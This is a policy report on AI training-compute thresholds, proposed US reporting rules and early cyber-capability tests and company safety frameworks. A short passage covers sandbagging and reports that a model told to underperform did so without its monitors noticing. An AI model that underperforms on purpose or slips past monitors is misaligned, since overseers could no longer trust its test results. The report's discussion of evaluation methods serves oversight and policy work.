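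| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that help only through the lessons researchers learn from them | No |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, is the simplest case. The developer applies the same formula to the extra tokens and adds the result to the total.

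Computing for synthetic data, which an AI model generates for use in training, is harder to count because the developer may discard most of the data. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but must count the computing used to generate all 100. Generation can account for most of the total. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If one model does both and the samples are of equal length, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of computing and training on the 10 takes 60. A developer who applied the usual formula only to the 10 chosen samples would report less than a quarter of the total.

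Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts under the European rules. The annex doesn't list the attempts separately, but the general principle and the rule on synthetic data both suggest that developers should count the compute used for them too.

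Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is treated more leniently. The developer must count the computing used to generate the outputs, unless they are public, but not the computing used to train the stronger model. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations and then uses 5 × 10^24 to distill it into a smaller one. The smaller model's count is half the European threshold, even if it retains much of the larger model's ability to find software flaws.

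When a developer combines the weights of separately trained models, the merged model's training compute is the sum of theirs. Merging two models that took 6 × 10^24 operations each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above a 10^25 threshold even though neither original was.

Neither threshold counts the computing that a model uses while answering its users. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training*, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when it can reason at length or make repeated attempts. The paper also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. A large part of the later argument over reporting triggers was about how much these methods weaken the case for compute thresholds.

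### Estimates, errors and timing

The European Commission accepts any method of estimation if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore be acting properly even if the true figure were 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The Thomson figures show that guessing utilisation could easily cause a larger error. Developers must document their assumptions. The rules count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision.

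The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. A developer whose estimate is below 10^25 operations must keep monitoring the total while the model is in use, because the Commission counts everything the developer later does to the model as part of its development. A model released after 9 × 10^24 operations of training would cross the threshold if its developer then used another 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning.

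Developers report these figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no government has an independent technical way to confirm them or to check that a developer has disclosed all relevant training runs.

### Models that other people modify

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but the European Commission holds them responsible for the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical guide, the Commission presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the original figure is unknown and the modifier cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

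For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 10^25 operations to modify it, as much as the threshold for a new model, and still fall below the one-third guide figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become responsible only in exceptional circumstances, and according to the guidelines, few modifications currently qualify.

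The rule suits ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own products, but it suits cyber risk rather poorly. A group that fine-tuned a large open model on hacking exercises would probably use a tiny fraction of the original compute, yet could make the model much better at attacking computers. Because the one-third figure is only indicative, the Commission could still find that the capabilities had changed significantly, but it would first have to learn about the model. Executive Order 14110, by contrast, made the original developer account for easy modification.

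### How many models exceed the thresholds

The most detailed public list is still Epoch AI's, which stops around the middle of 2025. Epoch places 33 models at or above 10^25 operations and lists another 22 that are probably below that level but that it cannot rule out. It places two models above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below the American threshold.

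Later sources add little. An Epoch AI summary of findings, published in July 2026 or later, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May memo for the think tank Third Way, still relied on the 2025 figures and referred to "only a handful" of models above 10^26.

Forecasters expected the number of models above the threshold to rise quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run in each future year from trends in investment, chip prices and training time. It assumed that the sizes of other training runs would be distributed below the largest much as they had been in the past. This gave about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure ranged from 10 under cautious assumptions to 80 under aggressive ones.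 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

These forecasts depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every released version would get a higher number.

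The number of very large runs also depends on how companies divide their computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big developers have been using a lot of it on experiments to find better training methods before starting a long run. Under the European rules, most of those experiments would not count towards any model's total. A company's total computing use can therefore grow much faster than the figures it has to report.

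Epoch AI's list ends too early to show whether the forecast of about 30 models by the start of 2027 was right. A longer list might not show this either, because developers often withhold the numbers used in both formulas.

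## 2024: two proposed federal reporting rules

Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to write two sets of reporting regulations, one for cloud companies with foreign customers and one for AI developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the first on January 29, 2024, and the second on September 11. Neither had taken effect when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The drafts are still useful because they show what a federal reporting duty would require in practice and what problems companies expected.

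### The cloud rule of January 2024

The first proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as Trump's 2021 order on foreign hackers had directed, and to report those who trained certain AI models. The agency compared the identity checks to other industries' "know your customer" rules in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). It left out the customer's national identification number, which the 2021 order had listed, because it thought that checking these numbers would be too burdensome.

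The reporting half concerned large AI models whose "potential capabilities" might serve "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Such a model had to meet the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or have other "technical parameters of concern". It also had to have capabilities that could aid or automate some part of malicious cyber activity. BIS gave these examples:

- social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information
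- vulnerability discovery
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- data poisoning, which corrupts the data that other AI systems learn from
- selecting and prioritising targets
- generating or spreading disinformation or misinformation
- remote command and control of an attack

The cloud rule's list is much wider than the cyber example in Executive Order 14110, which concerned automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Unlike the order's example, the list would cover a model that could only write convincing fraudulent emails.

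The definition contained no number. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions later, as binding interpretations, and said these conditions might include a threshold for pre-training compute.

A cloud company would have had to report when it knew that a transaction with a foreign person resulted, or could result, in the training of such a model. Knowing included being aware that this was highly probable, so a company could not have avoided the duty by refusing to look. US resellers would have had the same duty. Foreign resellers would have had to report to their US supplier, which would have forwarded the report to Commerce. The proposed rule did not apply to the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies.

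BIS included some worked examples. In one, a US company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it credits for the US company's servers, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a covered model. In another, training has already begun when new insights into the model's capabilities show that it will meet the conditions. Both transactions are reportable, the second as soon as the company has reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.

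The deadline was 15 calendar days after the transaction or after the company learned of it. The report had to identify the customer and its ultimate owners, with their address, payment details, email, telephone number and the internet addresses they had connected from. It also had to describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- the type of AI chip
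- the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights
- any security incident in the past four years that gave someone unauthorised access to weights or source code

Commerce could ask for more information, and the company again had 15 days to answer. A company that broke the rule risked a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations carried a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

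### Would the definition have covered every large model?

BIS received 522 submissions, many about the definition, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover transactions involving all sufficiently large AI models.

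Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued that any model that can write computer code is potentially capable of malicious cyber activity, and that most of the latest language models can write code. Almost the only limit on the rule's scope was therefore the word "large," which BIS had not defined.

CSET's analysts supported the identity checks and recommended that BIS go ahead with those alone, postponing the AI reports until allied governments had adopted similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, foreign developers would move to cloud companies outside the United States, and allies would resent Washington collecting information about their firms' models. When BIS did return to AI reporting, they recommended that it set a compute threshold and keep adjusting it, which they called imperfect but probably the best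 option available. If the threshold was too low, officials would get more reports than they could review, and if it was too high, they would miss smaller models with worrying capabilities. A developer could also divide its training among several cloud companies so that none of them saw a total above the threshold.

They also asked BIS to explain why it wanted to monitor training at all, since the harm depends largely on how people use a model afterwards. A foreign hacker could skip training and run an existing open-weight model, as criminals had recently done with Meta's Llama 2. This is a serious problem for the rule, because Commerce would have learned from the AI reports about a foreign company training a very large model from scratch, but not about a criminal group running a downloaded one. The identity checks would at least have recorded who rented the servers.

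### The cloud companies' objections

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, asked BIS to replace the definition with the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. It conceded that the threshold would exclude powerful smaller models and cover some customers who use large amounts of computing for other purposes.

BSA also argued that the reports would violate the Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law that generally bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. Officials need a subpoena for basic details such as a name and means of payment, a court order for other records, and a warrant for the content of communications. The proposed rule would have required companies to report such basic details without any of these. SIIA (2024), another trade association, also called the proposal inconsistent with the Act.

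Cloud companies also said they did not have much of the information. BSA said many have contracts that prevent them from looking at what customers store or run, so they could not report a theft of a customer's weights. USCBC (2024), which represents US companies that do business with China, said BIS's expectations did not match what was feasible for the industry. CTA (2024), a technology trade association, said the training reports were so novel that BIS needed to consult more before proposing any rule.

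The complaint about missing information is weak for training compute, which a cloud company can roughly estimate from the chips and hours it bills. It is more convincing for what the customer is training and whether somebody stole the customer's weights three years ago, since the company doesn't need to know either to send a bill. BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own computing to the US government, with the cloud company checking only that they had done so. This would avoid most of the privacy problem and still expose a very large customer that had filed nothing, but the cloud company could not tell whether a filed report was true.

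### The developer rule of September 2024

The second proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), applied to US companies and individuals, and to anyone located in the United States. It changed several of the order's interim conditions:

| Condition | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
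| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity" |
| Network linking the cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | A single data centre | No condition |

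Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting higher speed. Excluding sparsity and requiring a faster network made the cluster test harder to meet. Dropping the single data centre condition made it easier to meet, because a cluster spread over several buildings might now count.

BIS reproduced the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, including its cyber example, but compute alone determined whether a developer had to notify the agency. The rule defined training to include pre-training and fine-tuning, but it did not explain whether developers should add the stages together. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold although neither stage did on its own. The European Commission's later guidelines would count both stages.

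BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It noted that the 10^26 figure was higher than the compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

### A developer's year under the rule

Developers would have to notify BIS every quarter, on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, of what they had done in the past quarter and what they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the developer would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a filing incomplete, the developer would have 14 days to correct it. Developers would have seven days to respond to any clarifying questions about their answers, unless BIS granted an extension.

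The questions had to cover at least four subjects:

- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber security around it
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the developer had done in response
- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security

As under the order, the red-team results included results from any hacking tests, but the rule did not require companies to run such tests.

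Suppose the rule had been in force and a US developer decided in March to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, starting in August and finishing in November. Its filings might have gone like this:

| Date | Filing | What BIS would learn |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | First notice, covering plans up to October 15 | The developer intends to start a large run |
| May | Answers to BIS's questions | The training plan, its security, and who will hold the weights |
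| July 15 | Second notice, covering plans up to January 15 | Any change to the plan |
| October 15 | Third notice | The run is under way |
| January 15 | Fourth notice | The run has finished |
| February | Answers to a new set of questions | Red-team results, including hacking tests |

Suppose that in early December the developer's testers find that the model can discover and exploit flaws in widely used software, and the company releases it on December 20. The rule did not require a report before release. If BIS sent its questions on January 20, the answers would be due on February 19, two months after the release. Officials would have had several months' warning that a large model was coming, but possibly no warning that it was good at hacking. If the model were open-weight, the answers would come too late to prevent its spread.

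A developer with no further large training runs or computing clusters to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned clients that the government could prosecute companies that failed to notify it and could compel them to produce the information.

### Did the Defense Production Act reach this far?

BIS based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry towards military needs. Three of the act's titles are in effect, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. BIS relied on Title VII, which contains general provisions, including a power to assess the industrial base.

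BIS had already used the power on AI developers on January 26, 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The Act keeps the answers confidential. The law firm Skadden (2024) points out that BIS could already survey industry and that the September rule would have made this survey continuous.

In its legal argument, BIS noted that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cyber security software already use AI. It argued that more capable models would improve those products, so the government needed to know how many US companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS said the government also had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use such models, and it used this point to justify asking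 for the results of hacking tests.

In November 2023, Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* predicted a debate over whether a president could compel these disclosures by executive order. By January 2024, the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were campaigning against the order's use of the Defense Production Act, according to *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), an article carried by AllSides. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to consider targeted reforms before renewing the Act.

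Mehra (2025) made the fullest legal case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The Act lets a president collect information "necessary or appropriate" to administer it. Mehra read this as limiting the power to the Act's purpose of securing goods and services for national defence. Past presidents mostly used the Act to address shortages of tangible goods, such as minerals, pipeline materials and vaccines, and AI was not in short supply. The order's stated reasons also included concerns about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with defence. Mehra added that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find sweeping powers in a law unless Congress clearly granted them.

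Much of this applies better to the order than to the BIS rule. The reasons BIS gave in September 2024 all concerned defence, and the Act expressly allows studies of the industrial base. Mehra also accepted that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Reporting the results of hacking tests is fairly close to that. The permanent quarterly schedule was harder to defend as an industry study.

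The order was revoked before any court had ruled on the question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thinks Biden's use of the Act made it harder for a company to argue that the law does not cover AI at all. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic to obtain its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein believes Hegseth probably meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting requirements Republicans had called overreach.

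### Comments on the developer rule

Industry objected mainly to the reporting schedule. BIS had estimated that reporting would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, called this a vast underestimate. It asked that companies report once or twice a year and have 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports only, because each report would require work from the computing, modelling, red-teaming, business forecasting and legal teams.

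An agency usually answers such comments when it issues the final rule. BIS had not issued one when the order was revoked, so the best reply to the companies came from another commenter. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported quarterly notices and argued that their costs were minimal compared with the cost of building a large model. Available estimates support this argument. In the cloud rule, BIS valued a lawyer's time at $157 an hour, including overheads. At that rate, 333 hours cost about $52,000. Even if the true burden were ten times higher, it would be less than 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a training run of 10^26 operations.

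Annual reports would also have left BIS unaware of some training runs until after they ended. A developer that filed in January would have described its plans up to July. If it then decided in March on a run from August to November, as in the example above, BIS would first have learned of it the following January.

Companies had a stronger case on confidentiality. BIS proposed to collect the notices by email, although it described the information as extremely sensitive. CCIA wanted a more secure method, and the Center for AI Policy, which otherwise supported the rule, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. CCIA and the Chamber also wanted BIS to state that the public could not obtain the reports through freedom of information requests.

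*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, objected to the compute trigger and asked BIS to use measures of performance instead. Omaar added that open-source projects might struggle to say who owned or possessed a model that many people had developed informally. This would rarely have mattered at 10^26 operations, since few informal groups could pay for a training run that large.

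The Center for AI Policy also urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. A statute would have removed most of the doubt about the Defense Production Act, and a new president could not have revoked it on the first day in office.

### The revocation and the fate of the proposals

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of his inauguration on January 20, 2025. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 directed agencies to review everything they had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new administration's policy.

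The order that the developer rule was meant to carry out is no longer in force. FR Tracker (2024), an automated index of federal rules, still labelled the rule "proposed" in February 2026, but that label is weak evidence of what Commerce intends. The rule's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, is still available. In October 2026, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration planned to use the Act to raise fuel production. Commerce could therefore try to survey AI developers again without a new law, as long as the Act remains in force.

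The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the proposed cloud rule's reports on AI training, but not for its identity checks, which came from Trump's 2021 order. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn either proposal.

A third measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, got further than the two proposals. BIS published the rule, an export control on the weights of large closed models, on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of president. It left out open-weight models, which anyone abroad could already download. Most companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule was not formally rescinded until November 2026, so its licence requirement for model weights stayed in US regulations for about eighteen months after Commerce said it would not enforce it.

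## 2023 to 2025: early hacking tests and the companies' own thresholds

Under its 2024 proposal, the Commerce Department would have collected the results of developers' hacking tests, but the proposal did not explain how to run them, and few people had much experience doing so. Between 2023 and 2025, academic researchers, the British and American governments and the developers themselves worked out ways to measure whether a language model could help an attacker. The largest developers also published safety frameworks, which name the capability thresholds at which a company will add safeguards.

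### Knowledge questions, hacking exercises and uplift studies

The quickest test is a set of multiple-choice questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li and colleagues, 2024) has 3,668 questions on hazardous knowledge, including 1,987 on cyber security, and a computer can mark a model's answers within minutes. Low marks are fairly good evidence that a model would be little use to an attacker, but high marks are much weaker evidence that it would be useful, because a model can know what a type of software flaw is and still be unable to find one in a real program. A course for defenders would also teach most of the material tested.

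A capture-the-flag task tests whether a model can use what it knows. The task's designer hides a string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness, and whoever recovers the string solves the task. Security students and professionals have competed in these exercises for decades. They suit AI testing because a model is very unlikely to guess the flag, so a program can score the result without an expert's judgement. But every task has a solution, which is not true of every real target, and usually nobody is defending the system. Partly for these reasons, testers later turned to simulated networks, called cyber ranges.

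A human uplift study measures how much a model helps an attacker who already has search engines and ready-made hacking tools, which neither of the other two methods does. Participants attempt similar tasks with and without the model. Meta ran one for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) with 62 employees, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither the experienced employees nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

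The order of the two stages makes this result more convincing, since practice alone might have improved the later attempt. However, each group had only 31 people, so anything less than a fairly large improvement would have been hard to tell from chance. Uplift studies also become outdated quickly, because recruiting and supervising volunteers is slow and the finding applies to one model with the tools of the time.

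### Cybench and human solving times

*Cybench* (2024), a widely used hacking benchmark, contains 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional-level competitions. The tasks cover areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The model receives a task description and access to a computer where it can run commands. It works until it submits the right flag or runs out of steps.

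The benchmark measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition, from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. These times don't rely on guesses about which tasks are hard, and they make a score easier to interpret than a bare percentage. But the fastest of many strong teams doesn't represent a typical professional, and a fairly easy task may have a long time because teams left it until late in the contest.

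The first scores, from mid-2024, were low. The best of the eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks (7 of 40) without guidance, and GPT-4o solved 12.5%. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

Cybench scores from this period are now of historical interest only, because the best models score close to 100% and the benchmark can no longer show which of them is more dangerous. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, solved 35.9% of the Cybench tasks the company ran when given ten attempts at each, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% under the same conditions that autumn. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving nearly all of them within 30 attempts. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores also rose quickly, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios'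 *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### Why the same model can get different scores

A test measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Much of elicitation is improving that harness and the instructions. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this work can matter. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises at about high-school level, Google DeepMind had reported 29% and another group 72%. Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% by letting the model plan, use common tools and try several times. Newer models account for part of the difference, but the methods were simple enough for any attacker to copy. An official relying on the 29% score would have badly underestimated what people could soon do with these systems.

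Developers have made this mistake with their own models. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step and best-of-N, which means keeping the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. Its earlier policy had specified amounts, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation. The 2024 version asked testers to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This standard is better but much harder for outsiders to check. Testers also have to forecast what attackers will do, because attackers can keep improving their harnesses after the test ends.

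Refusals also lower scores, because a model trained to decline hacking requests may fail a task it could have solved. Which version to test depends on what the tester wants to learn. The public version shows what an ordinary user can get, while a version without safeguards is closer to what someone could get from stolen weights or a modified open model. UK AISI had the safeguards disabled for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Executive Order 14110 similarly disregarded safeguards when determining whether a model counted as dual-use.

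Leaked answers inflate scores. Players often publish their solutions after a hacking competition, and a model trained on those pages may remember the answer without having the skill. Testers can reduce the problem by using recent tasks. When GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploit development in 2026, OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

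A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) recommends using a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability if testers cannot rule this out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing.

### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts can change a score more than any of this. Suppose a model solves a task in 10% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

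| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

A law that required a report at "a 50% success rate" would cover this model if testers allowed seven attempts but not if they allowed six. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the number of attempts, and preferably the harness and computing budget too.

Real attempts are not fully independent. A model that lacks knowledge a task requires will fail that task every time. If a model always solves the same 4 tasks out of 40 and no others, it scores 10% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 10% chance on every task also scores 10% on average with one attempt, but it averages 65% with ten, which makes it far more useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Publishing both single-attempt and ten-attempt scores would show this difference.

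The higher figure is more realistic for someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer, because they can try hundreds of times unnoticed. Reliability matters more in a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the intrusion.

### Early tests by the British and American institutes

UK AISI, which the British government set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, published its first results in May 2024. It had tested five language models, which it did not name. Several completed simple hacking challenges aimed at high-school students but struggled with those aimed at university students, which is consistent with the first Cybench scores.

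The American institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to models before and after release. It then worked with its British counterpart on pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In those tests, o1 solved 45% of the Cybench tasks, compared with 35% for the best earlier model tested. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

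These tests gave officials first-hand evidence, which they could not get from developers' reports, but the tests depended entirely on the companies' consent. A developer could decline or give the testers only a few days, and the institutes had no power to stop a release, whatever they found.

### The October 2024 national security memorandum

President Biden tried to make government testing permanent on October 24, 2024, six weeks after Commerce proposed its reporting rule for developers. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the cyber work between two agencies:

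- **The AI Safety Institute** was to lead voluntary, unclassified testing. Within 180 days, if companies cooperated, it was to test at least two frontier models before release, including for their ability to aid offensive cyber operations.
- **The NSA** had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how well models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. Its tests were to assess how far a misused model could accelerate an attack.

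Any agency that tested a model had to send the results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute would pass its findings to the developer and the president's national security adviser. It also had to report to the president at least once a year and say whether the available testing methods were good enough.

For the classified half, the NSA could build tests from its knowledge of which kinds of attack work against real targets. Keeping those tests secret would also have kept the answers out of training data. But outsiders cannot check a classified test, and a developer might not learn exactly why its model caused concern.

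The memorandum imposed duties only on agencies, while the proposed reporting rule would have imposed them only on companies, requiring them to hand over test results but letting them decide what to test. Together, the two could have given officials an early list of large models and the government's own measurements of some of them. The memorandum set no score at which a model became dangerous, and the only follow-up it specified for a model that did well at hacking was to give the developer the findings and any recommendations.

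### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The memorandum also required the institute to issue guidance within 180 days on measuring abilities relevant to automating offensive cyber operations. The institute had already released a draft, NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, for comment in July 2024, and it released a second draft in January 2025.

The voluntary guidance advised developers to forecast a model's dangerous abilities before training it, decide in advance how much misuse risk they would accept, and protect the weights from theft in proportion to the risk. It then advised them to measure the misuse risk, release the model only if they could manage that risk, and watch for misuse afterwards. The second draft added an appendix on cyber misuse and put more emphasis on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other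 tools.

Common methods would have made developers' reports much easier to compare. Without them, one company's 30% success rate might come from a single attempt at hard tasks and another's from ten attempts at easy ones. But NIST's draft set out good practice for testing without a pass mark, so two companies could have followed it and still chosen different thresholds. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the guidance, five days after NIST published the second draft.

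### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Meanwhile, developers had been setting their own thresholds. OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four risk levels from Low to Critical. A model rated Medium for cyber security would make skilled operators much faster at key tasks, for instance by cutting the time they need by more than half. A model rated High could develop exploits for high-value flaws in well-defended targets without human help, or carry out an operation from a detailed plan. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower.

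In April 2025 the company reduced the four levels to two, High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, argues that the lower levels had at least helped people think about how capable different models were. The lower levels would also have been useful for reporting, because a move from Low to Medium gives an early warning that a two-level scale cannot.

A model now reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. This is probably easier to meet than the 2023 wording, which required success against hardened targets. Critical has hardly changed. It requires a model to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human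 help, or to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

At the High threshold, OpenAI must protect the model's weights and add safeguards against misuse before release. It must also guard against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

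OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed either threshold by combining automated tests with expert assessments, rather than relying on a score alone. In December 2025 it said it would treat each new model as though it might reach High, and it first rated a model High in February 2026. A news summary, *GPT-5.4 System Card*, links the new safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from that month, and says that in March GPT-5.4 became the first general-purpose model to have them.

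On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, after the model developed working exploits for previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI released Astra two days later but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers.

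The release came less than a month after the first warning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, which was also a response to a security incident involving other models, and a longer delay to its largest planned run. But OpenAI itself wrote the standard for Critical safeguards that it had to meet to end its required halt, and it judged that it had met that standard.

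OpenAI plans to replace this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of it dates from 2023, when models were still far from reaching its highest thresholds.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, which set two cyber thresholds. A model would cross the first if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the second if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting national infrastructure.

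Google DeepMind's definition of its cyber threshold became less specific over time. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defined cyber uplift as significant help with high-impact attacks, enough to cut their overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. An uplift study could at least try to measure that reduction. The version in force since April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026) has a single cyber level, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks that the company would expect additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. To apply this definition, the company must estimate what the model can do, how many attacks would follow and how much damage they would do.

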